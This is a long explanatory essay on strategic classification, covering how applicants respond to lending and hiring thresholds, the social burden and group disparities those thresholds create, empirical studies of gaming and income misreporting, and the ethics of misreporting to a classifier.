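At a threshold of 70 the lender makes no mistakes, but three qualified applicants have to spend different amounts to get a loan worth 1. The applicant with a score of 62 spends 0.80, the one with 66 spends 0.40, and the one with 70 spends nothing. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) argues that any fixed threshold treats similar people unequally in this way.

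The 2018 paper proves that the trade-off holds whenever reaching a higher chance of being qualified always costs more. Under that condition, any threshold that makes the lender more accurate than the ordinary threshold, which ignores applicants' responses, also increases the social burden. The paper recommends weighing accuracy against social burden and often choosing a threshold in between. For example, a university might stop requiring a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if the scores barely improve its decisions.

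The proof takes the costs of changing features as given, so it applies to a lender that can only change its rule. A lender that could reliably detect misreports could keep the threshold at 60 and spare qualified applicants the expense, though it would have to pay for audits.

Qualified applicants may also misreport to meet a stricter threshold. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* proves, under the same assumptions as its result about higher thresholds, that qualified people manipulate more when a lender anticipates manipulation. The lender doesn't mind, because these people repay, but it means that some of those who misreport to a strict lender are people it wanted to accept.

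### Groups that start lower or pay more

The *social gap* is the difference in social burden between two groups. One cause is that qualified people in one group tend to have lower scores. Suppose an employer counts grammatical errors in job applications because careless people make more of them. Careful applicants who aren't native speakers also make errors, so non-native speakers score lower even if they are just as likely to be qualified.

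The gap can also come from unequal costs. If two groups have the same scores but each point costs one group κ times as much, the gap is κ − 1 times the other group's burden. With κ = 2 in the example above, the gap is 0.06 at a threshold of 65 and 0.24 at 70. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* proves that raising the threshold widens the gap when costs differ in this way. Raising the threshold also widens the gap when scores differ, under a technical condition that holds when costs are proportional to distance.

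The paper illustrates this with 301,536 credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. On this scale, lenders typically require 58 for their best rates. Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. When the cost per point was the same for everyone, the gap in burden grew with the threshold, and it grew faster when points cost more. The difference in scores is real, but the costs are assumed, so the data can't show how large the burden is. The paper suggests that the wage gap also makes it harder for Black borrowers to reduce debt, which would widen the gap in burden further.

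Whether applicants improve or misreport depends on which costs them more. In the running example, improving costs 0.05 per point, and misreporting costs a fixed 0.30 plus 0.01 per point. The table shows what happens when one or both of these costs are doubled for a group.

| Group's costs | Who improves | Who misreports | Who gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the running example | up to 7.5 points short | everyone further away | nobody |
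| Improving costs double | up to 3.3 points short | everyone further away | nobody |
| Misreporting costs double | up to 20 points short | nobody | everyone further away |
| Both cost double | up to 7.5 points short | 7.5 to 20 points short | everyone further away |

A group whose members find it harder to improve their features will misreport more, even if they are no more willing to lie than anyone else. A lender that saw only the difference in misreporting could easily mistake it for a difference in honesty.

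### One threshold for two groups

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that a lender can't fully correct for manipulation with a single rule if two groups have different costs. The model includes only manipulation, such as test preparation that raises an exam score without preparing the student for college. The lender knows each group's costs but has to use the same rule for both, since the law rarely allows separate rules for protected groups.

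Suppose again that people with a score of 60 or more are qualified. A point costs 0.10 in the lower-cost group, so its members can profitably gain up to 10 points. A point costs 0.20 in the higher-cost group, so its members can profitably gain up to 5. The lender would need a threshold of 70 to judge the lower-cost group correctly and a threshold of 65 for the higher-cost group.

| Threshold | Lower-cost group: wrongly accepted | Higher-cost group: wrongly rejected |
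|---|---|---|
| 65 | true scores of 55 to 60 | nobody |
| 67 | true scores of 57 to 60 | true scores of 60 to 62 |
| 70 | nobody | true scores of 60 to 65 |

A threshold below 65 would be easier for qualified people to reach, but the lender would accept additional unqualified people from both groups and no additional qualified ones. A threshold above 70 would reject additional qualified people without keeping out any more unqualified ones. A lender that wants to minimize mistakes therefore stays between 65 and 70, where every mistake is either accepting an unqualified person from the lower-cost group or rejecting a qualified person from the higher-cost group. Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern also holds with many features if the cost of each change is proportional to its size.

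If the groups are equally large and their scores are evenly spread, every threshold from 65 to 70 produces the same number of mistakes. The choice of threshold only changes which group the mistakes affect, so a lender that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the threshold that spares the higher-cost group.

### A subsidy that harms the people who receive it

Hu and colleagues show that a lender who subsidizes the higher-cost group's expenses to offset the unequal costs can leave both groups worse off, because the lender chooses the subsidy and the threshold together.

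In Hu and colleagues' example, the groups are equally large and scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Raising a score from x to y costs 12(√y − √x) in the higher-cost group and 8(√y − √x) + (y − x) in the lower-cost group. People are qualified at scores of 0.3 or above in the higher-cost group and 0.4 or above in the lower-cost group. The thresholds differ because social disadvantage can lower a group's scores. The lender minimizes the sum of its mistakes and three quarters of its spending on the subsidy.

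| | Without a subsidy | With the lender's best subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Share of the cost that higher-cost applicants pay | 100% | 56% |
| Wrongly accepted in the lower-cost group | 0.272 to 0.4 | nobody |
| Wrongly rejected in the higher-cost group | nobody | 0.3 to 0.348 |
| Cost to a higher-cost applicant who scores 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The subsidy helps higher-cost applicants reach a higher threshold, so the lender can raise the threshold to keep out unqualified members of the other group. The applicant who scores 0.35 pays a smaller share of the cost of passing, but that cost is now much larger. Some qualified people in the subsidized group can no longer pass, and nobody in either group is better off.

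If the threshold had stayed at 0.398, the same subsidy would have cut that applicant's cost to 0.26. But unqualified members of the higher-cost group with scores as low as 0.23 could also have passed, which gives the lender a reason to raise the threshold. Hu and colleagues recommend that a lender trying to help a disadvantaged group keep classifying people as it did before the subsidy.

The paper's theorem proves that such cases exist, not that they are typical. But the paper also gives examples with simpler costs, including one where the lender counts rejecting a qualified person as twice as bad as accepting an unqualified one. In some cases, both groups and the lender would be better off if nobody could manipulate.

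### Why subsidies for improvement can narrow gaps

In *To Give or Not to Give?*, Chen and colleagues find that recourse subsidies can reduce differences between groups. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because their subsidy lowers only the cost of real improvement, while the earlier subsidy paid for manipulation. An outside body can also fund their subsidy, and the lender's classifier stays fixed.

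This benefit depends on the classifier staying fixed. In the running example, someone 6 points short pays 0.30 to improve, or 0.15 with a 50% subsidy. If the lender then raised the threshold by 6 points, this person's cost would return to 0.30 even with the subsidy, and someone with a score of 60, who previously passed at no cost, would pay 0.15. Both would at least become more likely to repay, which would not happen if they manipulated their features instead.

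Chen and colleagues measure two gaps. The first is the difference in the share of rejected applicants who improve, and the second is the difference in the extra cost of improving when the lender withholds advice. They prove that a larger subsidy always reduces the second gap if the public profiles stay the same.

However, that proof adds up the extra cost over everyone the lender rejected and assumes the same cost per point in both groups. The gap it measures exists only because one group has more rejected members. The theorem is therefore of little use for studying groups whose members each face a higher cost to improve.

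The gap in improvement, by contrast, can grow and then shrink as the subsidy rises. Suppose everyone is 10 points short and misreporting costs 0.40, while improving costs 0.50 in one group and 1.00 in the other. Without a subsidy, everyone misreports. The lower-cost group starts to improve once the subsidy exceeds 20%, but the other group needs more than 60%. A 30% subsidy therefore creates a gap, and a 70% subsidy closes it.

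The simulations show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues compared white and non-white law students, men and women in the income data, and younger and older German borrowers. Weak subsidies could widen the gap in improvement because they mostly helped people whose costs were already low, who came mainly from the advantaged group. Strong subsidies made this gap smaller than it was with no subsidy and greatly reduced the gap in extra costs. The paper labels subsidy sizes inconsistently, so it is hard to tell how large a subsidy has to be before the improvement gap starts to narrow.

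The simulated costs were random and did not depend directly on race, gender or age. The gaps came from differences in people's features, which put some groups further from an accepted profile. If disadvantaged people also face higher costs for each step, as seems likely, a subsidy would presumably have to be larger to close the gap. Giving more help to people with higher costs would avoid much of the problem, as long as the lender didn't respond by raising its threshold.

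### Fairness constraints and the incentive to improve

A lender can also try to treat groups equally by constraining its acceptance rule. One common constraint, *equality of opportunity*, requires it to accept the same share of qualified people in each group. Another, *demographic parity*, requires it to accept the same share of all applicants in each group.

Equal acceptance rates don't guarantee equal burdens. Suppose two groups each have ten qualified applicants and the lender rejects one from each. One rejected applicant is 2 points short and can improve at a cost of 0.10, while the other is 15 points short and faces a cost of 0.75. The rule satisfies equality of opportunity, but one group's social burden is 7.5 times the other's. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) makes the same point about recourse in general.

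Fairness constraints can also change how much applicants improve. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, the lender may set a different threshold for each group, and it typically meets a fairness constraint by lowering the threshold for the disadvantaged group and raising it for the advantaged group. The paper proves that, when improvement is feasible, these changes can reduce improvement in the disadvantaged group and increase it in the advantaged group.

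This happens because the applicants nearest the threshold misreport in this model. In the earlier example with uncertain success, lowering the threshold from 62 to 56 to help a group would lead its unqualified members to misreport instead of improving. Past differences in scores and qualification alone can produce this effect, even when costs are equal.

A lower threshold does help the group in other ways, because more of its members pass without doing anything and fewer qualified members need to manipulate. It can also lead to more improvement if the nearest applicants improve, as they do in the running example.

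The paper tests its result with credit score data in which about 34% of African American and 76% of white borrowers were qualified at the start. Manipulating cost 0.2 and improving cost 0.3 in both groups. When the lender ignored applicants' responses, fewer African American borrowers ended up qualified under either fairness constraint than under no constraint. Demographic parity lowered their threshold especially far, so many passed without changing anything and others passed by manipulating.

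When the lender anticipated responses, more borrowers in both groups became qualified, and the increase was larger for African Americans. This improvement brought the groups closer together, so the lender could achieve demographic parity with only a modest change in thresholds. The lender that ignored responses checked fairness against borrowers' original features, so its decisions no longer met the constraint after borrowers responded.

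These results depend on improvement being low-cost and very effective. In a version with all four racial groups in the data, almost everyone became qualified under the lender that anticipated responses, which is hardly realistic for credit. With the cost of improving raised to 0.9 and the cost of manipulating cut to 0.1, nobody improved. Even the lender that anticipated responses then had to change its thresholds substantially to meet the constraints, and the lower threshold for African American borrowers led more unqualified applicants to manipulate.

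## What applicants do in practice

A full test of the best-response rule would measure what each applicant would have to spend or risk to improve and to misreport, then record which they choose. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers have instead observed real changes in some settings and false reports in others.

Apple's program offers some evidence that many rejected applicants are willing to spend months improving their finances by paying down debts. In *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, Olckers and Walsh cite a January 2024 announcement that more than 200,000 people had been approved after completing Path to Apple Card. But the completion rate can't be calculated without knowing how many people started the program, and the announcement doesn't show how many of the new cardholders kept up their payments.

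### Paying people to change how they use their phones

In Kenya, many people borrow small sums through phone apps that base credit scores on how applicants use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, describe a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule and then took $30,000 in a day. To study such behavior, they built a similar app with a research center in Nairobi and recruited 1,557 people to install it. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid people each week according to how they used their phones.

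In some weeks, participants received the same payment whatever they did, which showed their normal behavior. In other weeks, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behavior, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. In the last part of the experiment, the app offered them up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them, based on their phone use, as having a trait such as high income or intelligence.

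Björkegren and colleagues used the weeks with a single reward to estimate what each behavior costs to change. They assumed that adding Δ actions a week costs ½cΔ², so each additional action costs more than the last. Someone who earns b for each action does best by adding b/c actions. Because they chose b at random, they could estimate c from how much people's behavior changed. Their estimates imply the following for a typical participant.

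| Behavior | Estimated c | Additional actions a week at 1 cent each | Cost of ten additional actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 | 2 cents |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 | 24 cents |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 | 56 cents |

Calls are harder to change than texts, and receiving a call depends on someone else. Björkegren and colleagues list estimates for more than 60 behaviors in the appendix to the 2026 version of their paper. For instance, paying people hardly changed the share of time they spent within half a kilometer of the research center. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as someone at the 10th.

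These costs are hard to guess without an experiment. When Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers in related fields, to predict how Kenyans would respond, the correlation between predicted and measured costs was only 0.30.

Björkegren and colleagues then compared a standard rule, which weights behaviors by how well they predict a characteristic when nobody responds to the rule, with a robust rule, which weights them by how well they should still predict it after people respond. To identify people with high incomes, the standard rule added 0.625 cents for each call made and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, at 0.542, but cut the weight on texts to 0.107 because people can easily change how many they send.

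The table shows the typical payment error, averaged over all the characteristics. An error is the difference between what the app paid someone and what it would have paid based on their true characteristic.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behavior, no reward | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, rule explained | $4.64 | $4.13 |
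| Model's prediction for an explained rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |

When participants knew the rule, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's. Compared with a secret standard rule, the error was 23% higher when the standard rule was explained and 9% higher when a robust rule was explained. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

The last two rows also test the best-response model. It predicted the robust rule's error well but overestimated the harm from explaining the standard rule. The explanation raised the error above its level under normal behavior by only about a quarter of the predicted amount. Participants may have misunderstood the rule or not bothered to exploit it fully. A lender that assumed perfect best responses would therefore have expected much more gaming than occurred.

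Participants who didn't know the rule often guessed wrong. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behavior were in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when the app explained the rule. In the income challenge, those who had to guess tended to send more texts, which lowered their payment, although this could be due to chance.

All of this was proxy gaming. Participants made the calls that the app recorded, so they didn't misreport anything, but making calls didn't raise their income. They also had no realistic way to improve, since few people can raise their income within a week. The experiment therefore measures the cost of gaming, but not how many people would have preferred to improve honestly. It may also underestimate that cost for real loans, because the app openly invited people to act like high earners and they had no reason to feel guilty.

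### Income and assets on mortgage applications

American mortgages from before the 2008 financial crisis provide evidence about misreports. Many lenders offered low-documentation loans, which did not require borrowers to prove their income with tax forms or bank statements. The industry called these "liar's loans". In terms of the earlier models, the chance of an audit was close to zero.

*Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) studied 721,767 loans that one large bank made between January 2004 and February 2008. Low-documentation loans made up 70% of them, compared with 20% in a national database. The researchers couldn't see borrowers' true incomes, so they estimated how much borrowers overstated them.

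1. Among borrowers who proved their income, they measured how it varied with credit score, age, sex, race and neighborhood.
2. They used this relationship to predict the income of each low-documentation borrower.
3. They treated the difference between reported and predicted income as an estimate of the overstatement.

Low-documentation borrowers reported incomes 28.7% above the prediction on average, with a median of 20.0%. This method assumes that such borrowers don't earn more than similar people who provide proof. That seems reasonable for employees, because those with high incomes could usually get better terms by proving them. Jiang and colleagues left out self-employed borrowers, who often can't provide the usual proof even when their income is high.

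The method is much less reliable for individuals. Borrowers' characteristics explained only about 7% of the variation in verified income, so someone who reported more than predicted may have had a well-paid job. The study therefore estimates the average overstatement but not the share of borrowers who lied.

Loan performance supports the view that many low-documentation borrowers overstated their incomes. Among borrowers who proved their income, those with higher incomes were less likely to fall behind on payments. Among low-documentation borrowers, those who reported higher incomes were more likely to fall behind. Jiang and colleagues separated reported income into a predicted part and an unexplained part. Borrowers with higher predicted income missed fewer payments, while those with higher unexplained income missed more. On fully documented loans, borrowers whose income exceeded the prediction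 missed slightly fewer payments, presumably because that income was real.

The pattern was strongest for low-documentation loans made through independent brokers. An increase of one standard deviation in unexplained income was associated with a 4.0 percentage point increase in the chance of falling behind. Among loans with the same terms, the increase was only 1.4 points. Most of the difference came from loan size, since people who reported more income could borrow more. A borrower who misreports income can therefore be approved for a larger debt than their true income can support.

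The bank did little to protect itself. It charged only 0.08 to 0.30 percentage points more interest on low-documentation loans, and it sold more than 85% of all its loans to investors. Those sales passed much of the loss from defaults to the investors, so the bank had less reason to audit than the lender in most models, which bears that loss itself.

In *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications During the Credit Expansion*, Mian and Sufi looked for misreporting in 3,014 American zip codes by comparing the growth of income on mortgage applications with the growth of income that residents reported to the tax authorities. Between 2002 and 2005, income on applications grew an average of two percentage points a year faster.

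Mian and Sufi's evidence points against the innocent explanation that richer people were moving into poorer areas. People who moved into the zip codes with the largest gaps did not have better credit scores than those already living there. The number of high-income residents fell relative to other areas, and income grew more slowly afterwards. These zip codes also had more low-documentation loans and more mortgage fraud of other kinds. Mortgage defaults there rose sharply from 2005 to 2007.

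The gap measures how quickly overstatement grew in an area, so it can't show how many people lied or by how much. But it comes from a different source than the bank's records and doesn't depend on predicting anyone's income, so the agreement between the two studies is more convincing.

Borrowers misreported other facts too. Some said they would live in a house they were buying as an investment, which usually got them a lower interest rate. Elul, Payne and Tilson find that these borrowers performed substantially worse than both similar borrowers who lived in their houses and similar investors who admitted to being investors. Their loans made up nearly one sixth of those in default by the end of 2008.

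The standard game predicts a cluster of reports just above the threshold. *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (Garmaise, 2015) found a similar pattern, with significantly more borrowers reporting assets just above a round number than just below one. Those just above were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on payments, in a sample where 20% of borrowers did so. When nobody had verified the assets, the difference was more than 40 points. Honest rounding alone would hardly explain such a large difference in missed payments.

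Round numbers aren't necessarily the lender's real thresholds. Borrowers may have picked figures that sounded good enough, which is cruder than the exact best response in the models. Garmaise also found the most misreporting in areas with low financial literacy or low social capital. This suggests that misreporting doesn't require an expert understanding of the rule, though people in these areas may have relied more on brokers.

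Researchers disagree about how responsible brokers were for the falsification. In Princeton SPIA's *How Income Fraud Made the Housing Bubble Worse* (2015), Mian and Sufi point to press reports that brokers overstated incomes on loans meant for sale to investors. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida conclude that borrowers were essentially responsible. The brokers' role matters for the cost comparison because brokers earned money mainly by arranging more loans and did not have to repay them. A broker who filled in a false figure would have spared the applicant the effort of misreporting and perhaps some of the discomfort, and might not have warned them about the risk of default.

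The mortgage evidence fits the prediction that people misreport more when lenders check less. It doesn't prove that weak checks caused all of the misreporting, since people who already intended to lie could choose a low-documentation loan. It also doesn't show what they would have done if lying had been harder. They might have saved for longer, bought a cheaper house or given up. Ambrose and colleagues note that after the crisis, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required lenders to document borrowers' incomes more thoroughly.

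### The lies people don't tell

Laboratory experiments can measure how often people lie when they can't be caught. In a common design, participants roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. Researchers can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they can tell from the average report whether people in the group did. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 such studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries.

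People gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, whereas everyone would have reported the best number if only acceptance, effort and audits had mattered. If the highest payment were $1 and honest reports earned 50 cents on average, people would take home about 62 cents, gaining 12 of the 50 cents available from lying. The result was similar when the payment was 500 times larger and when people repeated the choice up to 50 times.

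Abeler and colleagues ran further experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. In one, participants drew from an urn in which either 10% or 60% of the draws paid the higher amount. The share who lied was almost 30 percentage points larger with the 60% urn, where claiming the higher amount looked less suspicious. In another experiment, people lied less when the researchers could recover the true result, even though lying carried no penalty. Changing what participants believed about other people's reports made no significant difference.

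Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want to be honest and to be seen as honest. In their simplest model that fits the results, a person loses a fixed amount of utility for telling any lie, plus an amount that rises with the probability that someone who makes that report is lying.

A fixed inner cost of lying, ℓ, raises the cost of misreporting in the best-response rule to c_M + ℓ. For an applicant d points short in the running example, improving costs 0.05d and misreporting costs 0.30 + ℓ + 0.01d. Improving costs less for shortfalls up to 7.5 + 25ℓ points, and misreporting is worthwhile only for shortfalls up to 70 − 100ℓ points.

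| Inner cost of lying | Who improves | Who misreports | Who gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 7.5 points short | everyone further away | nobody |
| 0.2 | up to 12.5 points short | 12.5 to 50 points short | everyone further away |
| 0.4 | up to 17.5 points short | 17.5 to 30 points short | everyone further away |
| 0.5 or more | up to 20 points short | nobody | everyone further away |

With a fine of 1, an inner cost of 0.2 deters lying as much as 10 more audits per 100 approved reports, at no expense to the lender. A modest inner cost can also reverse the pattern in which the applicants nearest the threshold cheat. In the example with uncertain success, an inner cost of 0.3 makes misreporting as expensive as improving, and improving is more likely to work, so everyone up to 12 points short of the threshold improves.

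The inner cost of lying varies from person to person, so applicants with the same finances may choose differently. For someone 15 points short, improving costs 0.30 more than misreporting, so they improve if their inner cost is above 0.30 and lie if it is below. A lender therefore couldn't tell which applicants would lie from their financial costs alone.

The second part of the cost, the discomfort of seeming dishonest, depends on what other applicants do. Suppose it equals half the share of approved reports that are false. It then adds 0.10 to the cost of misreporting when 20% are false and 0.30 when 60% are. This would discourage further lying as lying spreads. Under a fixed audit budget, each additional misreporter lowers everyone else's chance of an audit, and the added discomfort would partly offset that effect.

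Loan applicants are probably less honest than these experiments suggest. A mortgage is worth far more than any laboratory payment, and an applicant who badly needs a home may find lying easier to justify than someone reporting a die roll does. The mortgage studies can't settle this because nobody knows how much more borrowers could have gained by exaggerating further. Still, a model that leaves out people's reluctance to lie will tend to predict too much lying, especially when the gain is small.

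### Cover letters written by AI

Generative AI has made one kind of proxy gaming, tailoring cover letters, much easier. In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs, introduced a tool that writes a cover letter for a particular job with one click. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers could not see which letters it had written. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analyzed 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023.

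Tailoring was measured by comparing the words in each letter with those in the job advertisement. Using the AI tool raised this measure by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had previously written less tailored letters gained the most. Most people submitted the AI's draft with little or no editing. There was some evidence that access to the tool increased a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, but this result was not robust.

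A tailored letter had been useful to employers because it took effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that on the same website, before these tools spread, workers who put more effort into their applications were more likely to complete the job successfully. A letter one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering their price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. After the tools spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would complete the job.

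Cui and colleagues likewise found that the correlation between tailoring and hearing back fell by 52% after the launch. It fell even for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which letters those were. Employers relied more on the website's reputation score, which summarizes past work, and its correlation with hearing back rose by 22%. Tailoring lost more value among employers who had recently hired for similar jobs, perhaps because they noticed sooner that the letters had changed.

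Employers thus shifted weight from a feature that had become easy to change to one that was still hard to change, much as a lender does when it refits its model. This favors people who already have a record of completed jobs over newcomers, who may be just as able but can no longer show it in a letter.

The effect on the whole market is less clear. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market without informative letters, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs after the letter-writing tool launched. The tool wrote only 17% of the letters, and their data cover about five months of its use, so a larger effect could have appeared later.

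*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright) shows that AI can reduce an evaluator's mistakes if it improves experts' applications more than those of non-experts. But in the paper's experiments on hiring and start-up investment, AI made evaluators worse overall at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones, by 4% to 9% according to Columbia Business School.

None of these studies measures how often applicants make false claims. A worker who uses an AI tool to tailor a letter may still describe only real experience. To find out whether AI has increased misreporting, researchers would have to take applications from before and after the tools spread and check the jobs, degrees and skills in them against independent records.

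Even less is known about lending. AI could make payslips and bank statements easier to fake convincingly, so lenders could rely on them less to check income. It could also help lenders spot inconsistencies. No published study appears to have measured how much easier AI has made it to falsify a loan application, how many more people misreport as a result, or whether lenders now check more applications.

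## Whether an applicant may misreport

An applicant can use the best-response rule to find the action that benefits them most, but not to decide whether that action is right. In the running example, an applicant 15 points short gains more by misreporting, but the lie could still wrong the lender or other applicants. People's reluctance to lie in experiments doesn't establish when lying is wrong either, because it only shows how they feel about it.

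### What a rejected applicant loses

A moral case for misreporting has to start from the harm a rejection can do. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) describes someone who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to support a family, so a refusal upsets the whole plan. The paper also cites a Federal Reserve report that 46% of American adults could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something.

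Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse is valuable even to people who never use it. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls something a *robust good* if it provides a benefit across a range of possible situations and not just the actual one. A friend, for example, would still favor you if your circumstances changed. Similarly, people with recourse know that they would have a way to reverse a rejection, so they can make long-term plans and trust the institutions those plans depend on. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also offer an argument to followers of Immanuel Kant, who based human dignity on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life. People can hardly exercise that capacity if they can't find out what would change a decision about them.

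A successful misreport doesn't provide this good. It reverses only one decision, and only until someone checks, so the borrower can't safely plan around it. The value of recourse gives institutions a reason to offer applicants an honest way to reverse a rejection, but it doesn't by itself make misreporting permissible.

### An argument for misreporting

In *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, Keswani and Celis treat manipulation as a way for people to respond to unfair decisions. They call this recourse, although the word usually refers to real improvement. People in their model follow the usual best-response rule. Changing features can affect a person's true qualification in the model, but they concentrate on cases where it doesn't.

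In one of their examples, an automated filter on social media censors Black activists' posts just for mentioning race. The activists get past it by changing certain words or posting screenshots. Because the posts were inoffensive, the workaround makes the filter's decision correct. In their lending example, the two people who each received $1,200 ended up with different credit scores, although they were arguably about equally likely to repay.

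However, the best-response rule doesn't depend on whether the rejection was correct, so it describes a correctly rejected applicant equally well. Any justification has to come from outside the model. A complete argument for misreporting needs four premises:

1. The rejection was mistaken or unjust.
2. The applicant has no honest remedy at a reasonable cost.
3. The false report would bring about the decision that was due, without depriving anyone else of what they were due.
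4. When all of this is true, a person may use a false report to get what they are due.

People who think lying is always wrong will reject the fourth premise whatever the facts are. Those who accept it still have to show that the other three are true of a particular applicant. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano claim more cautiously that manipulating a blatantly unfair classifier "may be justified all-things-considered".

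An accurate decision can still be unjust. A bail model might predict better by using race, and most people would still object to it. An accurate rejection can also break a promise. For example, a university might tell a student what grade average its computer science program requires, then raise the requirement while the student spends a year retaking classes to reach it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose that institutions honor such advice indefinitely or until a stated date.

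### Four applicants

The first three premises fare differently depending on why the applicant was rejected and who else is affected.

| Applicant | Was the rejection mistaken or unjust? | Is there no honest remedy? | Would a false report bring about what was due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, but the score is noisy | mistaken, though perhaps not unjust | usually there is one | yes |
| Qualified, but the rule uses a discriminatory proxy | yes | sometimes there is none in time | yes, if it only undoes the proxy's effect |
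| Unqualified | usually neither | sometimes there is none | no |
| Competing for a fixed number of places | possibly | depends on the institution | uncertain, because someone else loses a place |

A lender may reject a qualified applicant because its data are wrong. The applicant has no need to lie if they can contest the decision, which Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call an appeal. They suggest that rejection notices let applicants who already fit the recommended profile appeal, and give the others until a certain date to change their features.

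If the data are correct but the model underestimates the applicant, there is no error to appeal. The applicant can still offer further evidence or try another lender. The lender also may not have done anything unjust, since every usable rule makes some mistakes. The argument for misreporting is therefore weak unless there is only one lender and it refuses to reconsider.

An applicant may have an honest remedy in principle but be unable to use it. Ustun and colleagues' hypothetical advice included opening a savings account, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano point out that this may be impossible for an undocumented immigrant. *From Explanation to Recommendation* proposes judging recourse by the capability approach, an ethical theory concerned with what people are really able to do and be. By that standard, the same advice could be reasonable for one applicant and not for another, even if it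 would cost them the same amount of money.

Institutions sometimes refuse to explain decisions because they fear gaming. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that people can game decision algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even when institutions disclose a lot. If they are right, many institutions could disclose more and so give rejected applicants a better alternative to misreporting than they do now.

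Suppose a lender subtracts 10 points from everyone in a mostly Black neighborhood, although its residents repay as often as other people with the same finances. The neighborhood then acts as a proxy for race. One resident would pass with a score of 64 but fails with 54 because of the deduction. If this resident gave a false address, the lender would approve someone it should have approved anyway. Another resident would score 52 without the deduction, which is still too low to pass. That person would have to inflate their income as well as give a false address, and the unfairness of the deduction doesn't justify inflating income.

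The argument for misreporting is strongest for the first resident, especially if a complaint would take years and the resident needs the loan now. The lender also has a weaker objection to being misled about a fact it had no right to use against the applicant. But most of Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's examples don't require a lie. A Black job-seeker can legally change the name on their CV, and a woman applying for an academic job can leave out signs of her gender. If leaving something out would be enough, the applicant doesn't need to lie, and the second premise is false.

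Rejecting an unqualified applicant is usually correct, so the applicant was not owed an acceptance, even if they have no reasonable way to become qualified. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a would-be pilot whose eyesight is too poor to fly and who could correct it only by risky surgery. Recommending the surgery might be cruel, but falsifying the eye test results would endanger passengers.

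Some applicants are unqualified because of past injustice, such as years of unfairly low wages. They may well be owed help, but a false report gets them a loan that they are still unlikely to repay. A recourse subsidy would help them more, because it would make them better able to repay.

**A fixed number of places.** Suppose a scholarship has ten places, and an applicant who deserves to be ninth comes eleventh because of a noisy test. If a false report moves this applicant up to ninth, it pushes out whoever was tenth. That person might have got in only because of the test's error, or might have deserved to be seventh and been underrated by the same test. The applicant cannot know which, whereas an appeal would let the selectors look at both cases. Even a correctly informed applicant may therefore fail to satisfy the third premise.

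### Applicants who wrongly think they qualify

Before misreporting, an applicant has to decide whether the rejection was mistaken. The applicant makes this judgment alone and has an interest in getting the loan. Suppose 100 rejected applicants have the same features, 40 of them would repay, and each has an 80% chance of correctly predicting whether they would repay.

- Of the 40 who would repay, 32 think they would.
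- Of the 60 who would default, 12 think they would repay.

If everyone who feels wrongly rejected misreports, 12 of those 44 people, or 27%, default. If only 10 of the 100 would repay, 8 people rightly think they would repay and 18 wrongly think so, which means 69% of those who feel wrongly rejected are mistaken. The lower an applicant's score, the less they should trust their belief that the lender got it wrong, even if they judge themselves well. Wishful thinking would make that belief even less reliable.

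The mortgage evidence also suggests that few misreporters were good borrowers whom lenders had underrated. In the data of Jiang and colleagues, borrowers with more unexplained income missed more payments than others. They would have repaid about as reliably as others if most misreporters had been good borrowers.

Applicants who misjudge their ability to repay may be badly hurt by the loan. If a borrower's family also loses its home, the false report has removed a check that might have protected them all, which weakens the reply that adults are entitled to take risks with their own finances. This objection does not apply to a borrower who really can repay.

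### Costs to other people

In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) examine the ethics and law of gaming, their word for manipulation in general. They use the word neutrally because people's motives for gaming range from parasitic to noble. They assess gaming by its effects on autonomy, accuracy, the fair distribution of benefits and burdens, and efficiency.

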